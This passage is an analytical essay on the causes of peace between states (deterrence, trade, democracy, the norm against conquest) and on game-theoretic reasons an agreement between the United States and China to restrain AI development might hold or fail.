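Van Beek and colleagues simulated 200 states with three possible leaders. They let the system settle for 50 rounds, changed one feature and ran it for 50 more. Better intelligence and stronger protection both reduced wars within each leader's order and between orders, so neither explains why rival orders fight so much. In the simulation, wars between orders became more common when disputes shifted from territory and resources to how countries should be governed. States then joined the leader whose principles they shared, which put likely enemies in different orders. This sorting led to fewer wars within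 orders and more between them, but did not increase the total.

Danger also leads states to form orders. More of the simulated states joined an order when they expected war to be more costly or were less sure of its cost. The Cold War fits this pattern, because tension between Moscow and Washington grew before the two blocs formed. Van Beek and colleagues argue that a Chinese-led order, if one forms, could likewise be a result of hostility rather than its cause.

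A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not that history worked that way. The model reproduces the random timing of wars that Richardson found, though other models could too. A more serious difficulty is that peaceful states may be the ones that join international orders. Braumoeller, in *International Order and Armed Conflict*, wrote that nobody knew whether NATO and the European Union had made their members peaceful or had admitted countries that already were. There have also been very few orders to compare.

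International orders have relied on force to very different degrees. Braumoeller described the Soviet order as relatively peaceful "under threat of force", and Soviet tanks crushed revolts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Concert of Europe is the better precedent for rivals who want to agree. Its five powers had no nuclear weapons and none dominated the others, yet they did not fight one another between 1815 and the Crimean War of the 1850s. They could cooperate because they were monarchies that feared revolution more than they feared each other, and they agreed to suppress it by force, sending troops to Italy and Spain.

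Braumoeller also suspected that the superpowers began to form an order of their own after the Cuban crisis, when they tried hard to become more predictable to each other. In 1963, for example, they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. He called this idea a hunch, without data behind it. If he was right, fear gave the superpowers a reason to cooperate, and cooperation made their deterrence less likely to fail by accident. Trade, democracy and shared norms may also have helped keep the peace, but their effects are harder to separate from those of orders because the members of the Western order had all three.

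### What deterrence needs

Deterrence is a general method, but it works only under certain conditions, each of which affects q, the probability of retaliation in the earlier formula. An attacker expects retaliation only if the victim can still strike back, identify the attacker and decide in time. If we treat these as separate steps with probabilities s, a and t, then q = s × a × t, and deterrence fails when any one of them is close to zero. Nuclear retaliation is so destructive that it can deter an attacker even when q is small. A milder punishment, such as economic sanctions, needs a much higher q.

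The most important condition for deterrence is that neither side can disarm the other by striking first. If both sides think a first strike would succeed, each has a reason to attack because the other might. This can lead to a war that neither wanted. A side that makes its weapons more accurate or finds a way to track submarines can therefore make both sides less safe.

The victim also has to know whom to punish, because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. Radar and satellites can trace a ballistic missile to its launch site within minutes, but the FBI took almost seven years to name a culprit for the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

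Leaders also need time to check whether a warning is real. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps ten minutes. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge that the alarm was false. A country can wait for confirmation if it is confident its weapons will survive an attack, but otherwise it may feel that it has to launch on a warning.

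Finally, rivals have to see enough of each other's capabilities to believe the threat. The American destroyer crews didn't know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, so it could not make them more careful. But too much visibility can undermine a deterrent. A submarine deters because the enemy knows that it exists but not where it is, so an inspection that revealed its position would make it easy to destroy. India and Pakistan each know that the other has the bomb, and Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, expects this to keep them from all-out war. He still considers their deterrence unstable, because they disagree about what the weapons are for and don't use their established crisis channels.

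## How much of the peace rests on trade, democracy and norms?

Deterrence restrains countries that might otherwise attack each other. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, but neither now prepares for war with the other, even though only France has nuclear weapons. Pinker attributes this kind of peace to Kant's three causes (democracy, trade and international organisations) and to changes in what people consider acceptable. These explanations are more hopeful for AI than deterrence, because they suggest that rivals can keep an agreement without constantly threatening each other. But they would have to apply to the United States and China, and most of the evidence comes from other pairs of countries.

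### Trade

War interrupts trade, so countries that trade heavily with each other have more to lose by fighting. Pinker relies on the best-known estimates of this effect, which come from *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001). Oneal and Russett studied nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992 to find what made a "militarised dispute" more or less likely. This is a dispute in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and most never become wars. The yearly chance of a dispute was 43 percent lower than for a typical pair when both economies depended on their trade with each other, 33 percent lower when the less democratic state was more democratic by one standard deviation, and 24 percent lower when the two states belonged to many of the same international organisations.

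With all three together, the chance fell by 71 percent. That figure is the product of the separate effects (0.67 × 0.57 × 0.76 = 0.29), so it isn't extra evidence for Kant's view that the three reinforce one another.

Peace may also cause trade, since merchants avoid places where they expect a war. Oneal and Russett therefore tested whether two countries' past trade helped predict their disputes after controlling for their past disputes. It did, especially for disputes in which soldiers died. Nathaniel Beck and colleagues had earlier found that the effect of trade disappeared when they controlled for the years since the two countries' last dispute. Oneal and Russett answer that trade recovers gradually after a dispute, so controlling for the years of peace hides part of trade's effect. Erik Gartzke and Jiakun Jack Zhang reviewed 25 statistical studies in 2015 and found that 13 linked trade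 to less conflict, three linked it to more, and nine found no clear effect.

Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that other features of capitalism matter more for peace than the amount of trade. Rich countries gain little by conquering land, because most of their wealth comes from skills and capital. Open financial markets also help governments bargain. A leader who makes a threat may scare off investors, and a rival who sees the leader accept that loss has reason to believe the threat without a fight.

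Trade between two rivals can make war between them less likely, but their trade with the rest of the world can make it more likely. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, treat war as the result of failed bargaining, as Van Beek and colleagues do. Each government is tempted to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, but the more the two would lose in a war, the less likely this bluffing is to lead to one. Trade between them raises that loss, while trade with other countries lowers it because each side can buy elsewhere what it used to buy from its enemy.

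Martin and colleagues found both effects in data on conflicts from 1950 to 2000. They then estimated how likely a military conflict would have been in 2000 if countries had traded as they did in 1970. These are their results for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart:

| Trade levels | Chance of a military conflict |
|---|---|
| As they were in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries back at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
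| Trade with the rest of the world back at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both back at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Thirty years of globalisation therefore raised the risk of conflict between neighbours by about a fifth. For countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, the effect was extremely small. The harmful effect of trade with the rest of the world was also more reliable than the benefit of trade between the two sides, which was no longer statistically significant when Martin and colleagues counted only conflicts in which a state used force.

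Critics of the commercial peace usually point to 1914. Britain was then the largest buyer of German exports, and the writer Norman Angell had become famous for arguing that conquest no longer paid. He was right about the costs, but war broke out anyway. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu replied in 2012 that the war began where economic ties were weak, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had fought a tariff war a few years earlier. Alliances then drew in the countries that traded most. This partly answers the critics, but it isn't very reassuring about the United States and China, because a clash over Taiwan or the Philippines could draw them in the same way. The war also fits poorly with the model of Martin and colleagues, which predicts that globalisation makes small wars more likely but worldwide ones less likely.

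### Democracy

The claim that democracies almost never fight each other has much stronger statistical support. The usual explanations are that voters suffer from wars and can remove leaders who start them, and that democratic politicians are used to settling disputes by compromise. Researchers are less sure of these explanations than of the pattern. For example, the United States helped overthrow the elected government of Guatemala in 1954 despite its politicians' habit of compromise.

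The main worry is that something else makes democracies peaceful towards each other, such as wealth or American protection. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that to explain this peace, a hidden cause would need to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. If 90 percent of democratic pairs had it, fewer than 2 percent of the others could. American protection probably fails this test, because the United States also protected many dictatorships during the Cold War, including several in Latin America.

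Imai and Lo consider their result at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. In the 1950s the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning against people who thought a gene or hormone might cause both smoking and cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a hidden cause could explain the link only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers.

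This calculation addresses only hidden third causes. Peace may still help countries become or stay democratic, and people can still dispute which countries count as democracies. Germany in 1914 is hard to classify because almost all adult men could vote for its parliament, but the Kaiser appointed the government.

Gartzke claimed that democracy's effect on peace vanished once he included his measures of capitalism. Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, traced that result to three choices in the analysis: Gartzke left out some communist countries and all years before 1966, controlled for world region, and handled time incorrectly. Dafoe concluded that the democratic peace was still among the most robust findings in international relations.

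The democratic peace can't explain peace between the United States and China, because China is not a democracy. A democracy and an autocracy tend to have even more disputes with each other than two autocracies do. The democratic peace is more relevant to relations among the countries that make advanced chips possible, such as the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their governments disagree about how strictly to limit sales to China, but nobody expects them to fight over it.

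The third of Kant's causes, international organisations, has the weakest support. Oneal and Russett report that when Scott Bennett and Allan Stam ran twelve tests of the Kantian theory, democracy was linked to peace in all of them, trade in nine and shared organisations in none. Oneal and Russett think this is partly because Bennett and Stam included pairs of countries too distant to have any reason to fight. Jon Pevehouse and Russett later found that only organisations made up mainly of democracies reduced conflict. If so, we shouldn't expect much peace from simply giving China and the United States seats in the same AI organisation.

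### The norm against conquest

A norm against conquest could restrain any government, whatever its political system. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, argue that this norm began with the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war. Before then, international law let a victor keep the land it had taken. Afterwards, a conqueror could hold land by force but not legally own it, so other states could refuse to recognise the gain.

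In *Outlawing war, it actually worked* (Gulf News), Hathaway and Shapiro summarize every known conquest since 1816. The average state's yearly chance of losing territory to a conqueror was 1.33 percent before the 1928 pact and has been 0.17 percent since the Second World War. The chance of at least one such loss over 75 years fell from 63 percent to 12 percent. The area taken each year fell even more, from about 114,000 square miles to under 6,000. Hathaway and Shapiro also point out that the victors of 1945 returned most of the land that aggressors had taken since 1928, including Manchuria and Ethiopia, but not land taken before then. The main exception was the Soviet Union, which kept large gains.

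The timing fits the pact less well than these averages suggest. According to *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, Hathaway and Shapiro's data show that conquest levelled off after the 1890s and then declined, decades before the pact. A single average for 1816 to 1928 hides this. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, also looks for restraint before 1945, in the behaviour of 19th-century empires. A critic writing for History News Network objected that the conquerors of the 1930s gave up the land they had taken only because they lost the Second World War. The victors had to retake that land by force, though the norm may explain why they then gave it back.

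Military force backed the norm against conquest even after 1945. American military power has been critical to preventing territorial conflicts, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, because American guarantees protected dozens of countries. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led force drove it out. The United States also seems to have followed the norm itself. Tanisha Fazal notes in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but did not try to take their land. Since it was strong enough to try, its restraint is some evidence that the norm has an effect apart from the force behind it.

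*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) is the most serious challenge. Altman collected new data on attempts to take territory and found that attempts to seize part of a country remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. Today it more often takes a small area quickly and hopes that the victim won't fight to get it back. States increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison, and seizures of such places have not declined. Altman therefore concludes that governments are avoiding acts likely to start a war, not changes to borders as such. On this view, the decline of war made conquest rarer, rather than the reverse.

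Altman's data can also support a more hopeful reading. The Economist reports that, outside small islands and unpopulated areas, violent bids for territory fell from about one a year to almost none. Both readings are correct, because the norm, or the fear behind it, protects places where many people live much better than it protects empty reefs. Seizing small or empty territory is still dangerous, since the attacker can misjudge what the victim will tolerate. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book on 175 attempted conquests since 1918, reports that such miscalculations started many of the wars after 1945.

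Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the most serious test of the norm against conquest in decades, because Russia tried to take over a whole country. One violation doesn't show that a norm has failed. How other countries respond matters more. In March 2022, 141 countries backed a UN General Assembly resolution deploring the invasion and only five opposed it, though China and India abstained. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves and armed Ukraine. By February 2025, a resolution calling on Russia to withdraw received only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it. A month earlier, Donald Trump had refused to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an American ally. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be more tempted by conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if other countries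 recognise the transfer.

### Peace without a common ruler

Some groups of neighbouring societies have given up war with one another without being conquered by a single ruler. Douglas Fry, who disputed Bowles's figures on foragers, calls them "peace systems". In *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships* (2021), Fry and colleagues compared 16 peace systems with 30 other societies drawn at random from a standard sample of the world's cultures. The peace systems include the villages of the Upper Xingu in Brazil, the Iroquois Confederacy, the Nordic countries and the European Union.

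Fry and colleagues rated each case on features they expected to help keep the peace. The peace systems scored higher on shared identity, social ties such as intermarriage, economic and other interdependence, and leadership for peace. They also had more values, rituals and symbols that discourage war. In a machine-learning analysis, the best predictors of whether a case was a peace system were norms, values and rituals that discourage war.

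These results show that such arrangements are possible in very different kinds of society, but not that norms create them. The norms could instead be a result of peace, since people who have lived in peace for generations will probably come to value it. With only sixteen cases, it is also hard to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together.

The cases also involve coercion. The Iroquois nations stopped fighting each other but destroyed the neighbouring Huron confederacy in 1649. In the Upper Xingu, villagers have killed people they suspected of witchcraft. The European Union's court can fine member states, and in 2021 it ordered Poland to pay a million euros a day for ignoring a ruling about Polish judges. Most EU members also belong to NATO. The Nordic countries come closest to peace by consent. When Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, both countries mobilised troops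 but then negotiated a separation and a demilitarised zone along the border.

Glowacki explains in *The Evolution of Peace* why some coercion is hard to avoid. A young man who raids the neighbours may win cattle or status for himself, while his whole group suffers the revenge. A few members can therefore start a conflict even when both groups want peace. Each group needs ways to restrain its own people, such as respected leaders, norms against raiding and punishment for those who break them. Groups also need ways to end a conflict after a killing, such as compensation. Glowacki adds that the institutions that let a group keep the peace also let it fight bigger wars, because leaders who can hold warriors back can also send them out together.

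So peace systems still use coercion, but they spread it among their members. Each member polices its own people and puts pressure on the others, but none rules the rest. This is closer to an enforced agreement between states than to pure trust or a world government.

### When trade becomes a threat

Trade can supply some of that pressure. A country that controls something others can't easily replace can threaten to withhold it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this "weaponized interdependence". The United States and China have both done it with goods that matter for AI.

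In October 2022, the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules also covered many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The Netherlands and Japan, which produce essential chipmaking machines, introduced their own limits in 2023. Oneal and Russett describe the usual motive for such controls as fear that a rival will turn its gains from trade into military strength. The trade most relevant to AI is therefore among the first that rivals will restrict, so it is least likely to give them a reason to cooperate when they need one.

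China's strongest leverage is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, missiles and factory machines. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. In October, China announced much wider rules, which covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case approval for uses in advanced chips. Three weeks later, the two governments agreed on a truce in which China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States suspended a recent extension of its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

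This looks more like deterrence than the friendly commerce Kant had in mind. Each side held back because the other could hurt it. It is much safer than nuclear deterrence, since a mistake closes factories rather than destroying cities. But trade threats lose force with use. When China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan looked for other suppliers, and China's share of its rare-earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade. China is now building its own chip industry, and the American government has bought a stake in a rare-earth mining company.

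Cutting off trade can provoke a war. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence on trade makes a country peaceful only while it expects the trade to continue. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941, when the Americans ended the sales to stop Japan's expansion in Asia. Japanese leaders concluded that they had to seize oil fields before Japan's reserves ran out, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

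There is a similar worry about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A war there would probably stop production, so every country that buys the chips has a reason to avoid war. China would have less to lose from a war if it could buy fewer of them.

### What could hold between the United States and China

Trade still gives the United States and China a reason for restraint, but a weaker one than in 2011, when Pinker mentioned it. In 2024 their trade in goods came to about $580 billion, or 2 percent of the American economy and 3 percent of the Chinese. China's exports to the United States then fell by about a fifth in 2025, while its total exports grew. In the model of Martin and colleagues, this combination of less trade between rivals and more with everyone else makes war more likely. Their estimates suggest that the effect is small for countries as far apart as the United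 States and China. It could be larger for China and its neighbours, several of which the United States has promised to defend.

The norm against conquest probably restrains both countries from large, open attacks, though we can't separate its effect from that of the fear of war. It is weakest where they are most likely to clash. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, so it denies that taking the island would be conquest. The disputed reefs of the South China Sea are the kind of small, empty places that states still seize. Altman (2021), in *The Future of Conquest*, warns that many of the most dangerous disputes set China or Russia against American allies over such places. Governments that respect a ban on invading countries but keep testing it at disputed reefs might treat a limit on AI the same way, avoiding obvious breaches and trying many small ones.

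The United States and China lack most of what Fry and colleagues found in peace systems, especially a shared identity. But they meet Glowacki's condition that each side must be able to restrain its own people. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. No world authority could punish him for breaking a rule that most scientists accepted, but a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Either government could also stop a company that broke an agreement on AI, if it wanted the agreement to hold. A government that wanted to cheat could use the same power over companies to do so.

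## Why might an agreement on AI be harder to keep than a peace?

A government may break an agreement on AI if it suspects its rival is cheating, or if it thinks cheating would win it a lasting advantage. Pinker uses a simple game to explain why people attack each other and why they now do so less often. Applied to AI, the game gives a rough idea of how reliable the checks on an agreement would have to be.

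### The Pacifist's Dilemma

In *The Pacifist's Dilemma*, a passage near the end of *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker imagines two sides that each choose between attacking and staying peaceful. He gives each outcome a number of points, which he calls arbitrary:

| | The rival stays peaceful | The rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | 5 (peace) | −100 (defeat) |
| Attack | 10 (victory) | −50 (war) |

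Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever its rival does. Attacking a peaceful rival gains it 10 points instead of 5, and attacking an aggressive one loses it 50 points instead of 100. So both sides attack and lose 50 points each, although both could have gained 5 by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Pinker argues that the historical causes of peace changed these numbers. A ruler can punish aggressors, for example with a penalty three times the 5-point advantage of attacking over staying peaceful. Victory is then worth 10 − 15 = −5, which is less than peace. Trade instead makes peace more rewarding. Pinker adds 100 points for it, which raises peace to 105, but any gain above 5 would make peace better than victory.

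Neither the penalty nor the gains from trade help a side that expects to be attacked anyway. Even if the ruler fines both sides in a war, a side that is attacked loses 65 points by fighting back and 100 by giving in. The two changes therefore turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers peace if it expects peace and war if it expects war. A ruler who reliably punishes aggressors also reduces the fear of being attacked.

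No ruler can penalize the United States and China, but Pinker thinks that the disapproval of other countries, occasionally backed by sanctions, can partly replace such a penalty.

### Playing the game more than once

Rivals who will meet again have another reason to behave. The following calculations use Pinker's points to illustrate this, and they are not estimates of anything real. Suppose the two sides play once a year, and any attack leads to war in every later year. An attacker gains 5 points in the first year, by getting 10 instead of 5, and then loses 55 points a year, by getting −50 instead of 5. Let δ be the value that a government puts on a point next year compared with a point now. Peace holds if

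5 ≤ 55 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 5/60.

A government would break the peace only if it valued next year less than a twelfth as much as this year, and almost any government is more patient than that. Pinker is less confident that repetition keeps the peace in practice, because each side tends to overrate its own strength and the justice of its cause, and reprisals can then turn into a feud.

Repeated dealings also fail to sustain an agreement if cheating leaves the other side unable to retaliate. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, they may be unable to keep that peace, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

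Suppose, then, that victory is permanent. A side that cheats successfully gets 10 points every year from then on, and a side that the rival catches in time gets −50 every year. If q is the probability of being caught in time, honesty pays when

5 ≥ 10(1 − q) − 50q, which means q ≥ 5/60.

The fraction is the same, but it now measures the chance of detection instead of patience. Patience no longer matters because every outcome lasts forever, so a government that cares about the future has as much to gain from cheating as to lose by it. The agreement holds if the rival has more than a one-in-twelve chance of noticing an attempt to cheat and stopping it.

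That threshold is low because the prize is only 10 points. If a permanent victory in AI were worth 1,000 points a year, honesty would be the better choice only when q was at least 995/1,050, or about 95 percent. Getting caught would have to be close to certain because the gain from cheating would be much greater than the loss, the reverse of nuclear deterrence.

An agreement is also harder to keep when cheating takes less time. If a secret project needs three years, inspectors who have a 63 percent chance of finding it each year will find it 95 percent of the time. If it needs only one year, they need a 95 percent chance of finding it in that year to do as well. Faster AI progress shortens such projects, so the same inspectors are less likely to catch them.

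A government may also cheat out of fear. Suppose the prize is again 10 points and a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is already cheating. The detection rate needed to deter it from cheating then rises from 8 to 16 percent. If it thinks the chance is 50 percent, the required rate rises to 50 percent. With a prize of 1,000 points, suspicion makes almost no difference to the required rate, because the temptation to cheat is already so strong.

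### Why rational rivals fail to make deals

Pinker's game has only two choices, but rivals can also bargain, as they do in the model of Van Beek and colleagues. Fearon asked why bargaining ever fails, when a deal would save both sides the cost of a war. Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost them c_A and c_B as shares of the prize. Both then prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. If the prize is $100, the odds are even and war costs each side $20, both are better off with any split that gives A more than $30 and less than $70.

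Fearon found three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal, and each has a counterpart in AI. The leaders may have private information and a motive to lie about it, they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

**Hidden progress.** If both sides in the $100 example are sure of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no split of the $100 can give both that much. They could correct the mistake by comparing their forces, but a state may spoil its plans by revealing them, and both sides are tempted to bluff. In one of Fearon's models, a state's claims about its willingness to fight don't affect the risk of war, because a bluffing state would make the same claims.

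AI progress is easier to hide than an army, and even a system's owner may misjudge what it can do. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that AI systems are hard to interpret. Goldstein is writing about conflict between people and AI, but two governments would have the same difficulty judging each other's systems. Inspections help, though they may reveal more than whether a state is complying. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state may prefer an arms race to inspections that expose its military secrets, and that this is most likely with general-purpose technology, whose civilian and military uses are hard to separate.

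Intentions are also hidden. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's work to a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. Only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to dominate its rival, so the rival has to decide whether to attack without knowing. With Pinker's points (5 for peace, −50 for war and −100 for defeat), the rival should wait only if it thinks the leading state is at least 48 percent likely to show restraint. A promise does little to raise the rival's estimate, since a state that planned to dominate would make the same promise.

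Two states that know everything about each other can still fight if one is growing stronger fast and can't credibly promise to keep today's terms later. Fearon stresses that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914, worry about Russia's growing army made Germany's leaders more willing to risk a war, although Fearon doubts that the worry was enough to cause one.

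Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. If war destroys a share d of what is at stake, and one side's chance of winning rises by Δ between one round of bargaining and the next, then patient rivals fight when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points in one state's chance of winning is enough to make its rival prefer to fight now. The speed of the change also matters. If a 25-point rise were spread evenly over ten rounds, it would be 2.5 points a round, and the states could adjust their deal each time. An AI breakthrough that changed the balance within months might leave no time to adjust.

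Under Powell's formula, no shift is large enough to make nuclear war worthwhile if the war destroys at least half of the prize, since the shift, Δ, can't exceed 1. But a state that fears falling behind has less destructive options, such as sabotage or quietly breaking the agreement. If the formula carries over to an act that destroys only 5 percent of the prize, a shift of little more than 5 percentage points would be enough. An agreement on AI could therefore collapse even if fear of nuclear war still kept the peace.

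Writers disagree about whether the AI race could lead to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk, mostly from commitment problems. Rendall and colleagues are doubtful, partly because leaders with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that would make an attack more likely, and according to the newsletter Import AI, much depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Anyone who warns governments about AI therefore faces a dilemma, because a leader who becomes convinced that it will decide the balance of power has more reason both to negotiate and to attack.

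Fearon points to a remedy from old-fashioned diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to fight. The equivalent for AI would be to share the technology or keep the two countries level. An article in Lawfare argues that a close race is a good reason for a truce, because both countries can then reach transformative AI at about the same time and keep the present balance. Conversely, a truce is hard to agree on when one side is ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal to pace development that leaves it permanently in second place.

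A concession can also weaken the side that makes it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war. A country that is behind in AI takes a similar risk if it agrees to stop its largest projects, since it may have less to bargain with when the agreement comes up for renewal.

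Fearon considers indivisible stakes, meaning prizes that only one side can have, the weakest of his explanations for war. States can usually pay each other, link one issue to another or take turns. Drawing lots is another option, which Mafia families have used to allocate building contracts. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If two states would have even odds in a war over something they can't split, both would do better to toss a coin for it and avoid the destruction, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

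Rivals seem unable to share being first to superintelligence, and it is hard to imagine a government giving up the attempt after losing a coin toss. But they care mostly about the power and wealth that would follow, which they could divide if each trusted the other to hand over a share after winning. A promise to do so is hard to believe if the winner's lead would last, because the winner would no longer need anything from the loser.

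### Would a lead last?

The 95 percent figure assumes that the prize is enormous and that the winner keeps it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that anyone could keep it. Several developers might reach advanced AI at nearly the same time, spies might steal it, or others might discover the same methods independently. Experts also disagree about what the lead would be worth. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether artificial general intelligence would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more people.

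If the lead is temporary, patience matters again. Suppose that a government that cheats successfully gains 1,000 points for one year, after which its rival catches up and both get −50 a year. Honesty is then the better choice if δ is at least 995/1,050, or about 95 percent, as before. But δ now measures how much a government values next year relative to this one, and the threshold corresponds to a discount rate of about 5.5 percent a year. Many governments use a lower rate when they plan roads and power stations, although a leader facing an election or a coup may be far less patient. So an agreement could survive poor inspections if both sides believed that any lead would be brief.

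Nobody knows how long a lead in AI would last. A six-month lead means little if progress is steady, but it could matter a great deal if the leader's AI speeds up its own research, because the gap might then grow. Governments will act on their beliefs about this, which may differ.

### When winning is dangerous

Winning the AI race is also worth less if it might end in disaster. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that it is rational for both the United States and China to show restraint in developing the most advanced AI. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that outsiders can verify and audit this restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that either race or pause, and finds that self-interest alone can lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence once the expected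 cost of a catastrophe is high enough.

We can use Pinker's game to work out how much danger this would take. Suppose again that a permanent victory is worth 1,000 points a year, but successful cheating has some chance of causing a catastrophe in which everyone loses 10,000 points a year.

| Chance that winning ends in catastrophe | Expected value of winning | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 95% |
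| 1% | 890 | 94% |
| 5% | 450 | 89% |
| 8% | 120 | 68% |
| 9% | 10 | 8% |

The danger does little to deter cheating until it is nearly large enough to cancel the whole prize, and then it deters strongly. Just above 9 percent, a government would not want to win the race even if nobody was checking. That threshold depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If it loses a government only 1,000 points, the danger has to reach almost 50 percent before the detection rate needed to deter cheating falls to 8 percent. Two governments that both take the risk seriously could still be on opposite sides of the threshold, and a government that puts the risk at 1 percent has almost as much reason to cheat as one that sees no risk.

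*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more basic objection. A catastrophe would hurt every country, whichever one caused it. If a government believes its rival will race regardless, it faces that danger whether or not it races too, so the danger gives it no reason to hold back. In Pinker's game, the government would compare −50 for racing with −100 for holding back. The harm from a catastrophe would lower both numbers equally, so it wouldn't change the choice, however large it was.

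This objection is correct only if a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Two countries racing each other will probably take more risks than one country that is well ahead. If joining the race raises the chance of a 10,000-point catastrophe by just half a percentage point, the expected loss from catastrophe rises by 50 points, which is as much as the government avoids by not losing the race. The objection is therefore weaker when more of the danger comes from haste rather than from the technology itself.

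The two arguments also concern different situations. Martin and Kelly compare a world where both countries hold back with one where both race, while the objection concerns a government that has already decided its rival will not hold back. Together, they describe a stag hunt, and *The Manhattan Trap* and an essay by Boris Babic and Brian Wong in Fortune (2026) describe the race in much the same way. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate in a stag hunt, since they could simply talk. But talking works only if both know they are in a stag hunt, and a government can't see how dangerous its rival believes AI to be. This uncertainty matters because, as Wagman (2026) states in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational only for a side with enough confidence that the other is also constrained.

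Other researchers think the game is less favourable to cooperation than that. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the game named in the title. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from a game that is even less favourable. In each round, the two sides get 2 points each if both cut corners on safety but only 1 each if both are careful, so without any danger they would gain nothing from an agreement. Being careful becomes better for both only when the risk to the careless side itself exceeds about 13 percent.

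*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends making whoever deploys unsafe AI pay for the harm, or sharing the prize so that coming first matters less. Liability might deter developers beforehand, but it is of little use after a catastrophe that leaves no courts. For sharing to work with a prize of 1,000 points and a 50 percent chance of being caught, each side would need to get 475 points a year from keeping the agreement, instead of 5. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes restraint, mutual assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the game, assurance reduces each side's suspicion that the other is cheating, and resilience makes defeat less bad than −100 points.

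### Could AI help rivals keep a deal?

Advanced AI might also weaken the causes of conflict that Fearon described. Two governments could let an AI inspector examine their secret projects and report only whether each was keeping the terms. To solve the commitment problem, they could put some of their weapons or computers under the control of a system that followed fixed rules and that neither could change alone. They might train that system together and keep it in joint custody. Human institutions can't offer such a guarantee, because a new leader can always ignore a predecessor's promise.

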